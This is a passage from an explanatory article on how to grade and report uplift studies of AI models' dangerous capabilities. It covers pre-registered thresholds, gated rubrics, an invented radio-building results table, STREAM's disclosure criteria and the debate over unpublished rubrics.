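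Testing the gates for a harmful project is hazardous because it requires a plan that works. Researchers can instead train and test graders on harmless procedures that require similar skills, and have a few experts review the real gates under tight security. This checks whether graders apply rules consistently but leaves the real gates largely untested.

### Fix the rules before grading starts

Before anyone grades a plan, the designer should write down the gates, the weights, the rule for omissions and the result that would trigger each decision. Someone who already knows the results can usually find a reason to drop a gate, and that can change the conclusion when working plans are rare.

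McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say what evidence would have led them to a different conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. In their invented example, a developer tells British and American government institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points. Reed and colleagues add that a developer can register an indicative set of results without binding itself to a rigid rule.

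The rules must also cover disagreements between graders. Amazon brought in another expert when two graders differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale or 30 percentage points on a probability. Graders can disagree on a gate only about whether a plan passes or fails, so the simplest rule is to add a third grader and take the majority. One of STREAM's sample passages describes excluding a question if graders still disagree after discussion. Losing a question does little harm in a long automated test, but an uplift study that excluded disputed plans could discard the only plan that works.

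Researchers will still be unsure about some gates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires sensitivity analyses, which check whether a conclusion holds under a different but reasonable choice. For a gated rubric, researchers can recalculate the working-plan share without each doubtful gate in turn. They should tell readers if, for example, removing one gate raises the share from zero to 20%.

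New evidence can justify changing a rule, as when Anthropic lowered its threshold for the protocol trial to an average of under 1.8 critical failures. The developer should then report the result under both rules. If the rubric changes, graders should also reassess some of the old plans. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mentions standardised task libraries and versioned evaluation infrastructure as emerging solutions, and both would make such comparisons easier.

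### Report four results together

A study should report the mean score, the distribution of critical-failure counts, the share of working plans with its confidence interval, and the failures at each stage. Graders need to keep grading after the first fatal error, or later stages will seem sound only because nobody checked them.

Suppose 60 beginners write radio plans, 20 in each of three arms, and graders apply the four gates. The results below are invented.

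| | Internet only | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 100 | 55 | 84 | 71 |
| Plans with no critical failures | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Plans with one | 3 | 18 | 3 |
| Plans with two | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Plans with three or four | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Working-plan share (95% interval) | 5% (0.1% to 25%) | 0% (0% to 17%) | 30% (12% to 54%) |
| Failures at tuning | 14 | 2 | 10 |
| Failures at the diode | 12 | 0 | 9 |
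| Failures at the amplifier | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Failures at battery direction | 12 | 20 | 8 |

A reader who saw only the mean scores would conclude that Model A helps most, and the average number of critical failures (1.1 with Model A and 1.7 with Model B) would support that conclusion. If they saw only the share of working plans, they would conclude that Model A is useless and Model B is the one to worry about.

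The second reading needs correcting, because the distribution shows that 18 of Model A's 20 plans are one mistake away from working. The failures by stage show that everyone who used Model A connected the battery backwards, so correcting a single sentence could raise the share of working plans from zero to 90%. When every plan in an arm fails the same gate, the gate itself may be faulty. That is unlikely here, because eight people with only the internet and 12 with Model B passed it. It is more likely that Model A gives everyone the same bad advice.

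The interval helps readers avoid overinterpreting Model B's result. The difference between six working plans with Model B and one in the internet arm could still be due to chance (p = 0.09).

As an early warning, both models' mean scores would justify further study. Neither result would support a claim that the model can't enable a working radio. Model B produces more working plans now, but Model A could easily overtake it after a small improvement, and a single ranking wouldn't show this.

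In a study of a harmful project, researchers should report failures only by broad stage, such as acquisition or production, because a count for each gate would reveal what the gates are.

### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 as a set of 28 criteria for the reports that accompany new models. Nine of the criteria concern how evaluators construct, grade and score a test. When people grade the answers, developers should disclose:

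- who wrote the rubric, what qualified them and whether anyone checked it;
- any scoring details that could affect the result, such as unequal weights;
- the number of graders, their qualifications and affiliations, and how the developer recruited them;
- what instructions the graders had, and whether they knew where the answers came from;
- how many graders judged each answer, how they settled disagreements and how closely they agreed.

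If an AI model does the grading, developers should name it, describe its instructions and say whether they compared its grades with those of human experts or another automated grader.

One of STREAM's sample passages describes a rubric that gives one point for each correctly described step and none for a step with a critical error. Under that rule, ten-step instructions for building a radio would still score nine out of ten if a critical error in one step left the radio silent.

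The current version of McCaslin and colleagues' criteria covers automated tests, and they warn that meeting the criteria isn't sufficient for an uplift study. For uplift studies, they provisionally advise researchers to explain how they chose the task and measurements, describe the participants and any training they had in using AI, and state what the sample is too small to show.

STREAM's criterion on scoring details would naturally cover gates. For a gated rubric, readers also need to know the number of gates, whether one failure makes success impossible or only unlikely, how graders treated omissions, and what skills they assumed the person carrying out the plan would have. STREAM doesn't list these four facts, but a critical-failure count is hard to interpret without them, and reporting them doesn't reveal what any gate is.

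Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At least one report partly met 16 of 23 criteria, and none met the other seven. No report included example questions from the tests or stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusions. All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, though they invited the companies to dispute their assessments. The reviewers didn't assess uplift trials, so their results don't show how well developers report those.

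### The dispute over unpublished rubrics

Ho and Berg complain that developers publish so little about many of their tests that outsiders have to take the results on trust. One of their examples is Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether anyone could reach its upper threshold of five times the control arm's average. Ho and Berg also point out that developers have an incentive to underreport risks, since a worrying result may bring extra safety measures that slow them down.

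Developers have a good reason to withhold the gates, since a list of fatal errors could help an attacker, and Reflection AI even left several key indicators out of its rubric. Ho and Berg accept that this risk explains some of the secrecy but write that it "seems unlikely to be the full story", because developers also omit details that seem harmless. They are right about the range of scores, which would help readers without helping an attacker. Anthropic has since partly addressed the complaint by publishing the number of points and gates in its protocol rubric.

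When details really are dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include its statement in the published report. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing example questions with the most sensitive parts removed, such as the name of a pathogen.

Such a statement is useful only if it does more than confirm that the assessor saw the rubric. The assessor could say how many gates are actually fatal, whether any are missing, and whether regrading a sample of plans changed the working-plan share. For the radio, an assessor might report that all four gates are necessary, that none is missing, and that regrading ten plans changed no result. Readers would then have good reason to trust the grading without learning the names of any parts.
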